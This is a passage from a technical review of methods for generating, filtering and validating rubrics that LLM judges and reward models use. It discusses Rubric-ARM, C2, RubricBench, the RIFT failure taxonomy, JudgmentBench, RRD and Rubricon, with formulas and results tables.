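$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[p(r)\,(1-p(r))\,\lVert u_r\rVert^2\right] + \mathrm{Var}_r\left(p(r)\,u_r\right)$$

The first part of the generator's variance has the same form as the grader's and comes from the grader being right on some attempts and wrong on others. The second part arises because the generator writes a different rubric each time, and each rubric changes the direction of the update. Generator updates should therefore be noisier than grader updates, especially early on, and the grader ought to become fairly reliable before the generator starts learning from it.

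The theorem holds only if the generator's gradients are not too small compared with the grader's. For a given value of *p*, this assumption is the conclusion rearranged, so the proof adds little. Xu and colleagues consider the assumption mild because the two models write texts of similar length. The grader's formula also leaves out the variation due to which rubric the generator wrote.

The experiments offer some support. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on the ten tests where the OpenRubrics models scored 70.1%, and taking the majority of five verdicts raised this to 76.2%. When the researchers trained the generator first in each round, the average fell to 72.4%. But about 70% of that drop came from one test of precise instruction following, where the score fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. Scores on this test seem unstable, since the untrained Qwen3-8B pipeline scored 8.1% on it in *OpenRubrics* and 21.9%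 in the Rubric-ARM paper. Both schedules alternate between the two models, so the comparison also can't show whether alternating is better than training them at once.

Gemini-2.5-Flash, a general-purpose model used for reference, scored 78.5% on the same ten tests. Rubric-ARM came fairly close with only two 8-billion-parameter models. It was also faster than the OpenRubrics models, which write longer rubrics, taking 33.5 seconds to judge 100 prompts compared with their 105.

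### Learning which rubrics mislead

In all these systems, the grader is supposed to follow the rubric, even a bad one. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested how much harm this can do. They had two 8-billion-parameter models, Tulu3 and Qwen3, write several rubrics for each of 300 difficult answer pairs, and used GPT-5 to rate the rubrics.

| Rubric given to the grader | Tulu3-8B accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B accuracy (%) |
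|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Rated high | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Rated low | 39.6 | 49.3 |

Most of the models' own rubrics barely changed the grader's confidence in the preferred answer, and helpful ones were rare. But the rubrics rated low reduced that confidence substantially. This measure of the effect is somewhat circular, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one.

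C2 learns to tell good rubrics from bad ones using nothing except preference labels. For each pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics and then judges the pair with each one. The method records how strongly the model favours the correct answer:

$$m(r) = \log\frac{P(\text{preferred answer} \mid r)}{P(\text{rejected answer} \mid r)}$$

Suppose that without a rubric, the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 60%, which is a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 80% increases the margin to 1.39 and counts as helpful. A rubric that lowers the probability to 30% reduces the margin to −0.85 and counts as misleading. A rubric that lowers the probability to 55% is neither, because the model still picks the right answer but with less confidence. If the model picks the wrong answer without a rubric, a helpful rubric has to make it pick the right one.

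C2 keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair. The generator trains on them with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. The grader trains with GRPO, with rewards for picking the right answer and for correctly labeling the rubric helpful or misleading. In use, the grader follows a rubric that it labels helpful. If it labels the rubric misleading, it judges the answers again without one.

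Kawabata and Sugawara also ran the comparison that *OpenRubrics* lacks. They trained Qwen3-8B on the same 5,000 preference pairs without rubrics, and it averaged 74.7% on four benchmarks. C2 averaged 78.5%. The grader trained without rubrics did about as well (78.4%) when it was given rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B. With Tulu3, C2 raised the average from 55.0% to 58.3%, while rubrics from Qwen3-32B raised it to 70.4%, so a weak model apparently can't teach itself to write rubrics as good as those of a much stronger one.

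C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as a single judgement without a rubric. It still led by about two points when the rubric-free grader used the same amount of computation on repeated votes. The misleading examples matter most, since Qwen3-8B's average on three of the benchmarks fell from 83.5% to 80.7% without them, compared with 82.0% when the generator was untrained.

### How much data the method needs

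A contrastive method can work with very few preference labels. Auto-Rubric used 70. CDRRM's generator averaged 85.6% after training on 1,000 examples, and only 86.0% with 12 times as much data. The 70 labels and 1,000 examples are impressively small amounts next to the 26 million pairs behind the Skywork reward model, but this comparison covers only the labels.

| Method | Labelled pairs | Model that wrote the initial criteria |
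|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | About 36,000 | GPT-4.1-mini |
| CDRRM | 3,000 for the generator | Qwen3-235B |
| Auto-Rubric | 70 | Qwen3-32B |
| C2 | 5,000 | The 8B model being trained |

In the first three methods, a stronger or larger model supplies most of the knowledge. A thousand examples can teach a small model how to compare two answers and format the result, but they can't teach it much medicine or law. The CDRRM generator also receives both answers as input, so it has less to learn. C2 doesn't use a stronger model to write its criteria, but its labels come from UltraFeedback, which got them from GPT-4. It also generates 16 rubrics for each pair, or 80,000 rubrics for 5,000 labels.

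Auto-Rubric is cheap to set up because it needs fewer labels. But for most of its benchmarks, the judge reasons through each comparison five or ten times, while a reward model like Skywork's needs a single pass. During reinforcement learning, the grader judges thousands of answers at every step, so the extra computation would soon cost more than the labels Auto-Rubric saves.

*EvoLM* (2026) uses no human labels. It builds preference pairs from the policy's own outputs, for example by treating an answer written with a rubric as better than one written without it. This gives the generator an unlimited supply of pairs. However, an answer written to satisfy a rubric tends to satisfy similar rubrics, including bad ones, so these pairs can reinforce the generator's existing mistakes.

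### Criteria that rationalise the label

The main weakness of the contrastive method is that the model knows which answer was preferred. It can therefore write convincing criteria to justify that choice, even if the criteria don't describe a better answer or the preference label is wrong.

Liu, Yan and colleagues print a rubric that seems to have this fault. A user asks whether JavaScript is a front-end or a back-end language. The preferred answer is short and complete, and the rejected one is long and breaks off mid-sentence. One hard rule reasonably requires the answer to be complete. The other requires a clear conclusion that sums up JavaScript's dual nature. This second rule favours the preferred answer, but the user never asked for a conclusion, and a correct one-sentence reply might fail it.

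The CDRRM prompt instructs the teacher model not to assume that either answer is better because of a label. But its output template has a field for the expected winner that is already filled in with "A", which reveals the label if the preferred answer always comes first.

Hiding the label would not solve the problem completely. The models in C2 saw both answers but no label when they wrote 16 rubrics for each pair. For 98% of the pairs with Tulu3 and 93% with Qwen3, at least one rubric led the model to choose the preferred answer and another led it to choose the rejected one. Some of these pairs may have been so close in quality that a small change in a rubric's wording could change the choice. But a method that keeps generating rubrics until one agrees with the label will nearly always find one, even when the label is wrong. For the same reason, discarding rubrics that disagree with the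 label can't remove rationalisations.

Auto-Rubric's results also suggest that criteria's success on the pair they were written for is poor evidence that they are sound. Criteria written for a particular pair picked its labelled winner 95.8% of the time on HelpSteer3, which has human labels, and 99.2% on UltraFeedback. On new pairs, each of the five general headings agreed with the label only 59% to 68% of the time when it favoured one answer over the other. Part of the gap comes from comparing a whole list tailored to one pair with a single general heading.

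Comparing two answers also can't reveal a fault that both share. If neither answer about the feverish baby mentions the correct dose of paracetamol, the comparison gives no reason to write a criterion about it. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that rubrics from OpenRubrics average 7.9 criteria on HealthBench, while the physicians' rubrics average 14.7. The OpenRubrics rubrics are also shorter than the experts' on two of the three other datasets. Length is only a rough guide to coverage, but we would expect shorter rubrics if comparisons miss some of what experts check.

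A generator that sees only the prompt can't tailor its criteria to a particular pair of answers. After training, the OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM generators see only the prompt, and *Rubrics on Trial* applies the same restriction to every generator it compares. Such a generator can still learn a bias that is common across the dataset. If labellers usually prefer longer answers, a generator trained like Rubric-ARM's can earn its reward on most pairs by writing criteria that favour thorough coverage, even when the user wanted a short reply.

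## Testing whether a generated rubric is sound

A rubric can explain a preference label and still be a poor guide to quality, so developers need to test it before training on it. They can test for two properties that educational testing distinguishes, reliability and validity. A rubric is reliable if an answer gets the same verdicts when it is graded again, whether by the same grader or a different one. It is valid if the verdicts track the quality the developer wants to measure.

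Suppose the fever rubric had only one criterion, that the answer is at least 300 words long. Graders would almost always agree, so the rubric would be almost perfectly reliable, but it would give full marks to a long answer that recommends aspirin. The criterion "gives sound medical advice" would name the right quality, but graders with different ideas of sound advice would disagree about which answers meet it.

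Agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence that a rubric is valid. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that a model given only the rubric's text, without the answer, predicted the graders' verdicts better than chance. Some of this predictability is harmless, because most answers fail a demanding criterion. But graders might also agree because the same wording pushes them all towards the same verdict. Small changes to a rubric's wording can shift verdicts in one domain without changing accuracy on a benchmark.

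### Comparing a rubric with a human standard

The simplest test of validity measures how often a grader using the rubric picks the preferred answer in labelled pairs. The test needs only labels, but a low score may come from grader errors rather than a bad rubric, and the labels may favour longer answers or a certain style.

Where an expert has written a rubric for the same prompt, a developer can check whether the two rubrics put a set of answers in the same order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* answers without ties, *LexRubric* (2026), a test of legal tasks, gives it as

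$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6D}{n^3-n}$$

where *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each answer's ranks under the two rubrics. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose five answers to the parent include one, T, that recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol. The expert's rubric has a criterion about the dose and the generated rubric doesn't.

| Answer | Expert's rank | Generated rubric's rank | Squared difference |
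|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| T | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/120, or 0.4. The same mistake lowers the correlation less when there are more answers. In a GRPO group of 16, a rubric could rank the worst answer first, keep the other 15 in the correct order, and still have a correlation of 0.65, even though training would then reinforce the worst answer most strongly.

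Generated rubrics can score well below that. *GenRubric* (2026) compares rankings on 700 prompts with expert rubrics in healthcare, finance, law and research. With rubrics from Qwen3.5-397B, a large general-purpose model, the correlation was 0.29.

Coverage, or recall, is the share of the expert's criteria that have a counterpart in the generated rubric. It shows what the generated rubric is missing, which a correlation can't. But a person or, more often, another model has to judge whether two differently worded criteria match, and the measure treats the expert's list as complete.

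All these tests assume that the human standard is right. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, argues that agreement with human graders is evidence of validity but not proof. In one study it cites, 15 or 16 graders marked each script from a German mock law exam, using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.5 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

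### How far generated rubrics fall short

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy a grader loses when it uses generated criteria instead of human-written ones. It uses 1,147 difficult pairs of answers selected from existing preference datasets, covering chat, instruction following, science, coding and safety. In many pairs the rejected answer looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident. Two annotators independently wrote criteria from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on. Most finished rubrics have four to six yes-or-no items.

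Each model then judged the pairs without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human rubric. These are the results for four of the seven models:

| Grader | No rubric (%) | Own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) | Gain from human rubric (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
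| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |

The 27% gap the paper reports is a difference in percentage points. As a relative improvement, Gemini 3 Flash's gain would be 47%. All seven models gained between 22 and 28 points. The grader and its instructions stayed the same, so the gain comes from the criteria. Some of the remaining errors with human rubrics come from graders misapplying them.

The selection of pairs probably makes the gap larger than it would be on ordinary data. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than chance, as we would expect if the pairs were chosen to fool models that favour long and polished answers.

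Generated rubrics mostly miss conditions that the user doesn't state. One prompt asks for Java code that converts every possible SQL database query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The human rubric requires the answer to say that covering all cases is unrealistic and which ones it handles. The generated rubric instead requires particular programming libraries and treats full coverage as possible. It therefore gives a higher score to an answer that falsely claims to handle everything than to an honest partial solution. The gap between generated and human rubrics is widest on safety prompts, where models often fail to write a criterion requiring a refusal. On these prompts, Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3% with its own rubrics and 91.3% with the human ones.

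Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing in the human rubric, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call these hallucinated. That term is too harsh. The longest generated rubrics average about 15 items, and if one of that length covered all five criteria of a human rubric with one item each, two-thirds of its items would still count as hallucinated. Many of the extra items may be sensible but unnecessary, so the low share of human criteria recovered is stronger evidence of a problem.

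Some of the human criteria are also debatable. One user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate and forbids calculating with a guessed one. Plenty of users would prefer a worked example at 3% that they could adjust.

More computation at inference didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics per prompt instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Two rounds of revision moved Gemini 3 Flash from 58.0% to 58.6% and then to 58.2%. Its accuracy was 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria and 85.3% with eight. These experiments prompted existing models, so they don't rule out gains from training a generator.

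### Nine ways a rubric can fail

A developer can't tell from a low score what to fix. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) name the faults a rubric can have in a taxonomy called RIFT (Rubric Failure Taxonomy). They developed it from 85 rubrics, some written by human experts and some by models. Three experts critiqued each of the first rubrics, GPT-5.2 grouped the critiques into candidate faults, and the experts revised these. They then applied the taxonomy to new rubrics and refined it, stopping after four rounds, when new rubrics revealed no new faults.

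The current version has nine failure modes. The first three in the table mainly reduce reliability, and the other six reduce validity. The examples are based on those in the paper.

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | Gives ten points for a "clear and sufficiently detailed" summary, without saying what counts |
| Ungrounded verification | Requires the correct totals for 30 invoices but doesn't supply them |
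| Non-atomic | Has a single item for a summary that is clear, accurate, concise and engaging |
| Missing criteria | Checks an email's tone and grammar, but not the 200 words and subject line the user asked for |
| Rigid | Requires a particular code library when any would do |
| Redundant criteria | Gives separate points for clear writing, clarity of prose and being easy to understand |
| Hackability | Rewards ten pros and ten cons without checking that they are relevant |
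| Misaligned | Requires academic citations in a haiku |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Gives five points for a memo's filename and one for the right recommendation |

The fever rubric has the last fault, because it gives urgent care too little weight.

To test automatic detection, Aich and colleagues took 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computer tasks and damaged half the criteria in each, using one failure mode at a time. They then measured 17 signals, such as the number of criteria and how similar they are to each other. One signal comes from a 1975 method for checking exam questions, in which *N* experts vote on whether an item is essential:

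$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here *n*ₑ is the number of experts who vote yes. If four out of five vote yes, the ratio is 0.6, and if two do, it is −0.2. The five experts in this study were characters played by GPT-5.5.

A simple classifier used the changes in the signals to identify which of eight faults the researchers had introduced. It was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The researchers tested weighting separately. When Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to read the rubric and name the fault, it was right 56.7% of the time. It classified only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification. The comparison favours the classifier, which used the difference between each damaged rubric and its clean original. Claude was given only one version and could also answer that nothing was wrong. A developer with a newly generated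 rubric has no clean original either, so 75% is probably optimistic for practical use.

The signals can also be misleading. Merging several criteria into one made the rubric worse but raised its average relevance score, because a broad criterion relates to more of the task. A generator rewarded for average relevance would learn to merge criteria.

Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to less essential criteria. But the GPT-5.5 characters judged which criteria were essential, so the experts' weights may have been right.

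### An audit of medical benchmarks

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) applied an earlier, eight-mode version of RIFT to three medical benchmarks. The main one was HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 physician-written criteria for 525 conversations. GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid (a single category in that version) and 29.6% as non-atomic.

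Other models gave very different figures. Across five detectors, the share of non-atomic criteria ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the share of hackable rubrics from 1.6% to 41.9%. Dixit and Hosseini measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Average agreement between pairs of detectors was only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the failure mode. The same models agreed well, at 0.74 to 0.88, on whether answers met the criteria, so models can apply a rubric consistently even when they disagree about its flaws.

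A majority of the five detectors flagged 55.9% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid, and 89.1% of the conversations as lacking a criterion that the prompt implied. These figures may reflect RIFT's limitations as much as the physicians' mistakes, because the physicians could have had clinical reasons for a strict or short list.

Dixit and Hosseini tested the effect of one fault, bundling several items into one criterion, by splitting the bundled criteria and grading the same answers again. If a criterion gives six points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs, an answer that mentions one sign gets all six. After the split, each sign is worth two points, so the same answer gets two. If the original criterion instead required all three signs, an answer that mentions two would go from zero points to four.

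On the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by about 8 points with one grader and 16 with another. Splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 19 points. Across the whole benchmark, splitting every bundled criterion lowered six models' scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points and left their ranking unchanged. On MentalHealthBench, where more than half of the "at least one" criteria are penalties, most scores rose, and the ranking again stayed the same.

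The stable rankings are reassuring for comparing models, but less so for training. A benchmark averages over hundreds of conversations, while GRPO compares answers to a single prompt, where a shift of several points could change which answer scores highest. The audit didn't test this. It also doesn't show that the split rubrics are better, because a physician may have meant one warning sign to be enough.

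### Rubrics that work for only one model

A reliable rubric should produce similar scores regardless of which model applies it. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models each wrote general criteria, usually five to eight, for each of four datasets, which covered dialogue, chatbot answers, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Each model then scored outputs with its own criteria, once with scored examples in the prompt and once without.

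The models were fairly consistent with themselves. The correlation between the two sets of scores was above 0.6 in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, but only 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini on biomedical summaries. Siro and colleagues then had other models apply the criteria that GPT-4o and Llama had written for two of the datasets. On dialogue, the scores for Llama's criteria correlated at 0.67 to 0.90 across models. Scores for GPT-4o's coherence criteria also agreed well across models, but those for its humour and politeness criteria did not. On biomedical summaries, the correlations ranged from −0.19 to 0.45, and many were close to zero.

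Siro and colleagues conclude that each model has its own "evaluation dialect", but the difference between the datasets suggests, more simply, that the models don't know enough biomedicine to apply the criteria. The models also did badly on the same summaries when they used criteria written by people. With these criteria, Mixtral's two sets of scores correlated at 0.76 with each other but at no more than 0.30 with human scores. Its scores were thus fairly reliable but not valid, and better criteria alone might not have helped.

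### Rubric scores against direct comparison

Even expert-written rubrics can miss differences that experts notice when they compare two answers directly. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as drafting a client memo. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels, prompted for excellent, good or intermediate work in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. For each task, some of the study's 51 practising lawyers scored an answer from each level with an existing expert rubric, while others compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one.

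The researchers pooled the judgements for each task and checked whether they recovered the intended order. The average Spearman correlation was 0.150 for rubric scores and 0.908 for pairwise comparison. Pairwise comparison was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement, compared with 4.7 for rubric scoring.

Those two correlations make the difference between the methods look larger than it is for a single judgement. With only three levels to rank, swapping two neighbours lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. Pooling judgements also amplifies a modest tendency. Individual lawyers chose the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time, and each pair of levels had about 17 judgements per task. If those judgements were independent, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. Individual rubric scores favoured the higher-level answer 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half,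 so the methods differ by about 13 percentage points per judgement. Pooling helps rubric scores less if the rubric doesn't reward the intended differences, because every lawyer who uses it then misses the same differences.

That seems to have happened here. When the lawyers scored answers from different levels on the same criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The rubrics came from an earlier benchmark and weren't designed to detect the six qualities in the prompts, so different rubrics might have done better.

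Length is a more serious problem. The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore asked some of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker answer with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers separate the effect of length, *L*, from everything else, *Q*, by assuming that length helps as much in one direction as it hurts in the other:

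$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070, so about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for excellent answers was associated with length. Some of this association may be legitimate, since a thorough legal analysis is often longer. The new answers may also have differed in quality. But if length were balanced, the excellent answers would win only 57.0% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different sets of pairs and nobody adjusted the rubric scores for length.

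Eight language models also recovered the levels better by comparing answers than by scoring them with rubrics, so the result is not limited to human judges. It is less clear whether the result would hold for other answers. In these answers, all six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but imprecise. The tasks came from American commercial law, and one model wrote every answer. Nagl still recommends rubrics as the default for grading legal work, because they let a candidate see and contest each decision.

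For training, the length result matters more than the ranking of the two methods, because a policy rewarded by these lawyers' preferences could probably earn much of its reward by writing longer responses. Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on either kind of judgement, so they didn't test this.

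## Filtering and repairing generated criteria

Using generated criteria without checking them can be worse than using none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with criteria it had written from the prompt alone. Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 41.5%.

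Guessing would score 50%, so these rubrics did worse than chance. Ties may explain part of this, because a coarse rubric often gives both answers the same score, and the paper counts an answer as the winner only if it scores strictly higher. *Rubrics on Trial* gives half credit for ties, and its rubrics written from the prompt alone scored between 62% and 76% on the four parts of JudgeBench, though with newer models. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain.

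### Splitting criteria that too many answers meet

Shen and colleagues' remedy is Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). The generator writes a first rubric, with 7.4 criteria on average, from the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the generator has to write two narrower ones.

One JudgeBench question concerns malicious prosecution, a civil claim against someone who brought a baseless criminal case. The first rubric required the answer to consider the claim's legal elements correctly. The final rubric lists those elements, such as malice and the absence of probable cause, so a grader who doesn't know the law can check for them.

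Each new criterion then has to pass two filters. The first removes a criterion if it favours answers from a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, over answers from GPT-4o. The second uses a language model to reject a criterion that contradicts an existing one or mostly repeats it. The process stops after about 15 rejections, usually with around 20 criteria.

A bound on the probability of choosing the wrong answer explains why repetition matters. Suppose *m* equally weighted criteria each favour the better answer by an average margin μ, with noise of variance σ², and the noise in any two criteria has correlation ρ. Then

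$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

The last fraction works like a count of independent criteria. Twenty criteria count as 20 if they are uncorrelated, but as only 4.2 if their correlation is 0.2. At that correlation, no number of criteria could count as more than five. The bound also requires μ to be positive, so RRD removes criteria that favour the weaker model.

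Some correlation remains after filtering, so RRD gives correlated criteria less weight. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores, the weights are proportional to

$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

where **1** is a vector of ones. Take three criteria that vary equally, two with a correlation of 0.8 and a third independent of both. The weights are 0.75, 0.75 and 1, so the correlated pair counts as 1.5 criteria instead of two. The calculation needs no preference labels. But without labels it can't distinguish criteria that repeat each other from criteria that agree because each of them tracks quality, and it lowers the weight of both.

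Shen and colleagues tested the method on JudgeBench and on PPE, a set of about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Rubric | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama | PPE, GPT-4o | PPE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt | 42.9 | 41.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
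| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 64.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 |

Rubrics generated with sample answers but without the rest of the method still did worse than no rubric in three of the four columns, while the full method did best in all four.

Much of the largest gain seems to come from Gemini's answers. The full method scored 62.3% on JudgeBench when GPT-4o supplied all the sample answers, so 11 points of the 17.7-point gain depended on also having Gemini's. JudgeBench questions have correct answers, and a rubric can include correct answers taken from a stronger model's responses. The instructions forbid criteria that answer the question, but the legal rubric comes close to doing so by requiring a response to state the exception that settles the case.

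The filters also let through unnecessary criteria. One user wanted a sales email for a website-speed service, as short as possible. The first rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final rubric has 30, including ones that reward an analogy, a case study, statistics and a description of the process. It drops the word limit and keeps only a vaguer criterion on concise language, so an email that met all 30 could hardly be short. In another prompt, the question is how many apples are left if there are 10 today and one was eaten yesterday. RRD added a criterion that rewards a creative story explaining why the number hasn't changed.

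### Keeping rubrics that recover the preference label

The simplest filter checks a rubric against a pair of answers already labelled better and worse. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu and colleagues give the finished rubric back to the model that wrote it, ask which answer is better, and keep the rubric if the model picks the labelled winner. When a prompt has several ranked answers, they keep the rubric if the model judges at least half of the pairs correctly with it, and they keep only those correctly judged pairs.

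This filter catches rubrics that clearly favor the wrong response. Passing it is weak evidence that a rubric is sound, partly because the model saw the label while writing and could tailor the criteria to it. The judge may also pick the winner whatever the rubric contains. Suppose the judge is right 65% of the time without a rubric and 85% of the time with a sound one. A rubric that has no effect then passes 65% of the time. If half of all generated rubrics are sound, the filter raises that share only to 0.85/(0.85 + 0.65), or 57%.

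A better test would use a second labelled pair for the same prompt, one the generator hadn't seen. Most preference datasets have only one pair per prompt, so a developer would have to pay for more labels.

### Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one

*Rubricon*, from the data company Handshake AI, replaces the label with an assumption about which model answers better. For each prompt, the pipeline collects five answers from a stronger model, GPT-5.1, and three from a weaker one, Llama 3.1 8B. The strong-weak edge of a criterion *c* is the difference between their pass rates:

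$$e(c) = \text{pass rate}_{\text{strong}}(c) - \text{pass rate}_{\text{weak}}(c)$$

If four of the five strong answers and one of the three weak answers meet a criterion, the pass rates are 80% and 33%. The edge is 0.47, so the pipeline keeps the criterion. If two strong and two weak answers meet it, the rates are 40% and 67%. The edge is −0.27, which is below the cut-off of −0.10, so the pipeline removes the criterion.

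A test based on eight answers is noisy. Suppose the stronger model meets a criterion 70% of the time and the weaker one 50%. Even if the answers are independent and the grader makes no mistakes, the measured edge will fall below −0.10 in about 18% of cases, and the pipeline will delete a useful criterion. If the two rates are reversed, the pipeline should delete the criterion but will keep it 41% of the time. The pipeline grades each answer three times, which reduces noise from the grader but not from the small number of answers.

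The assumption can also fail. Shen and colleagues, who introduced the comparison, warn that people may prefer caution, brevity, admitted uncertainty or a refusal where the stronger model offers none of these. For such topics they recommend turning the filter off, exempting certain criteria or checking against several strong models. Suppose GPT-5.1 tends to tell the parent of the feverish baby what dose of paracetamol to give without asking the baby's weight, while Llama only says to call a doctor. A criterion against doing this would have a negative edge, and Rubricon would remove it. The filter therefore tends to delete criteria that describe the stronger model's frequent mistakes, and a developer would need those criteria to train a better model. A positive edge can mislead too, since a criterion that rewards headings will have one if the stronger model uses more headings, whether or not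 they improve the answer.

### From five drafts to one rubric

Rubricon uses the edge twice, first to choose a draft and later to prune it. GPT-5.1 writes five rubrics for the prompt, and the pipeline keeps the one whose criteria have the highest average edge. It then adds criteria in four steps:

1. It takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
2. It breaks the prompt into separate requirements and writes criteria for any that the rubric misses.
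3. It generates deliberately bad answers, has a reviewer who sees only the task and the answer list the defects, and writes criteria for defects the rubric doesn't cover.
4. It generates an answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric, and has a reviewer list what is still missing.

The reviewers here are language models. Pruning removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that, according to a language model, an evasive or weak answer could meet. The pipeline then adds and prunes criteria once more.

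In one HealthBench prompt, a user says a friend has eaten peanuts and has a swollen throat and trouble breathing. Adding criteria to the generated rubric lowered its rank correlation with the physicians' rubric from 0.61 to 0.42, and pruning raised it to 0.93, though there were only eight answers to rank. One of the new criteria penalised answers for stating with certainty that this was anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The physicians' rubric has no such penalty, and pruning removed the criterion. But pruning also removed a criterion against telling the user that the situation is safe to manage at home. Current models rarely make that mistake, so the criterion does little to rank their answers, but it would matter if training pushed a policy towards making it.

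Across four benchmarks with expert rubrics, Rubricon's average rank correlation was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for RRD, the next best method. The paper reports this difference of 0.035 as a 9% improvement. The gap was largest on ACE, a set of 80 consumer tasks (0.385 against 0.316), though each figure has a standard error of about 0.04. It was smallest on the finance and law tasks of PRBench (0.516 against 0.497). On PRBench and HealthBench, both methods also received expert material, either step-by-step reasoning or an example answer. On the human preferences in RubricBench, Rubricon and the next best method scored about the same (59.8% and 59.3%).

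The correlations after each step show which parts of the pipeline help:

| Step | Average correlation | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Draft with the highest edge | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After adding from other drafts and from the prompt | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| After the deliberately bad answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| After the search for omissions | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |
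| After the second round | 0.428 | 32.3 |

Choosing a draft by its edge made almost no difference. The largest single gain came from writing bad answers and finding out what the rubric missed. Pooling all five drafts, duplicates included, gave a correlation of 0.402, higher than RRD's, but a pooled rubric has about 103 criteria, and the grader has to check every one of them for every answer. Rubricon also tried removing duplicates with a language model, as RRD does. Depending on the settings, the model either deleted distinct criteria or left duplicates in, and there was no consistent gain.

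### Comparing excellent answers

Llama 3.1 8B is so much weaker than GPT-5.1 that a criterion can separate the two without separating a good answer from an excellent one. According to *Rubrics on Trial*, the Chasing the Tail method (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) refines a rubric by identifying what distinguishes high-quality answers from each other.

The reason to concentrate on the best answers is that training amplifies errors at the top. With a penalty of strength β on drifting from the starting model, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where *R* is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose four answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1:

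| Reward | Probability after training |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72.9% |
| 0.8 | 26.8% |
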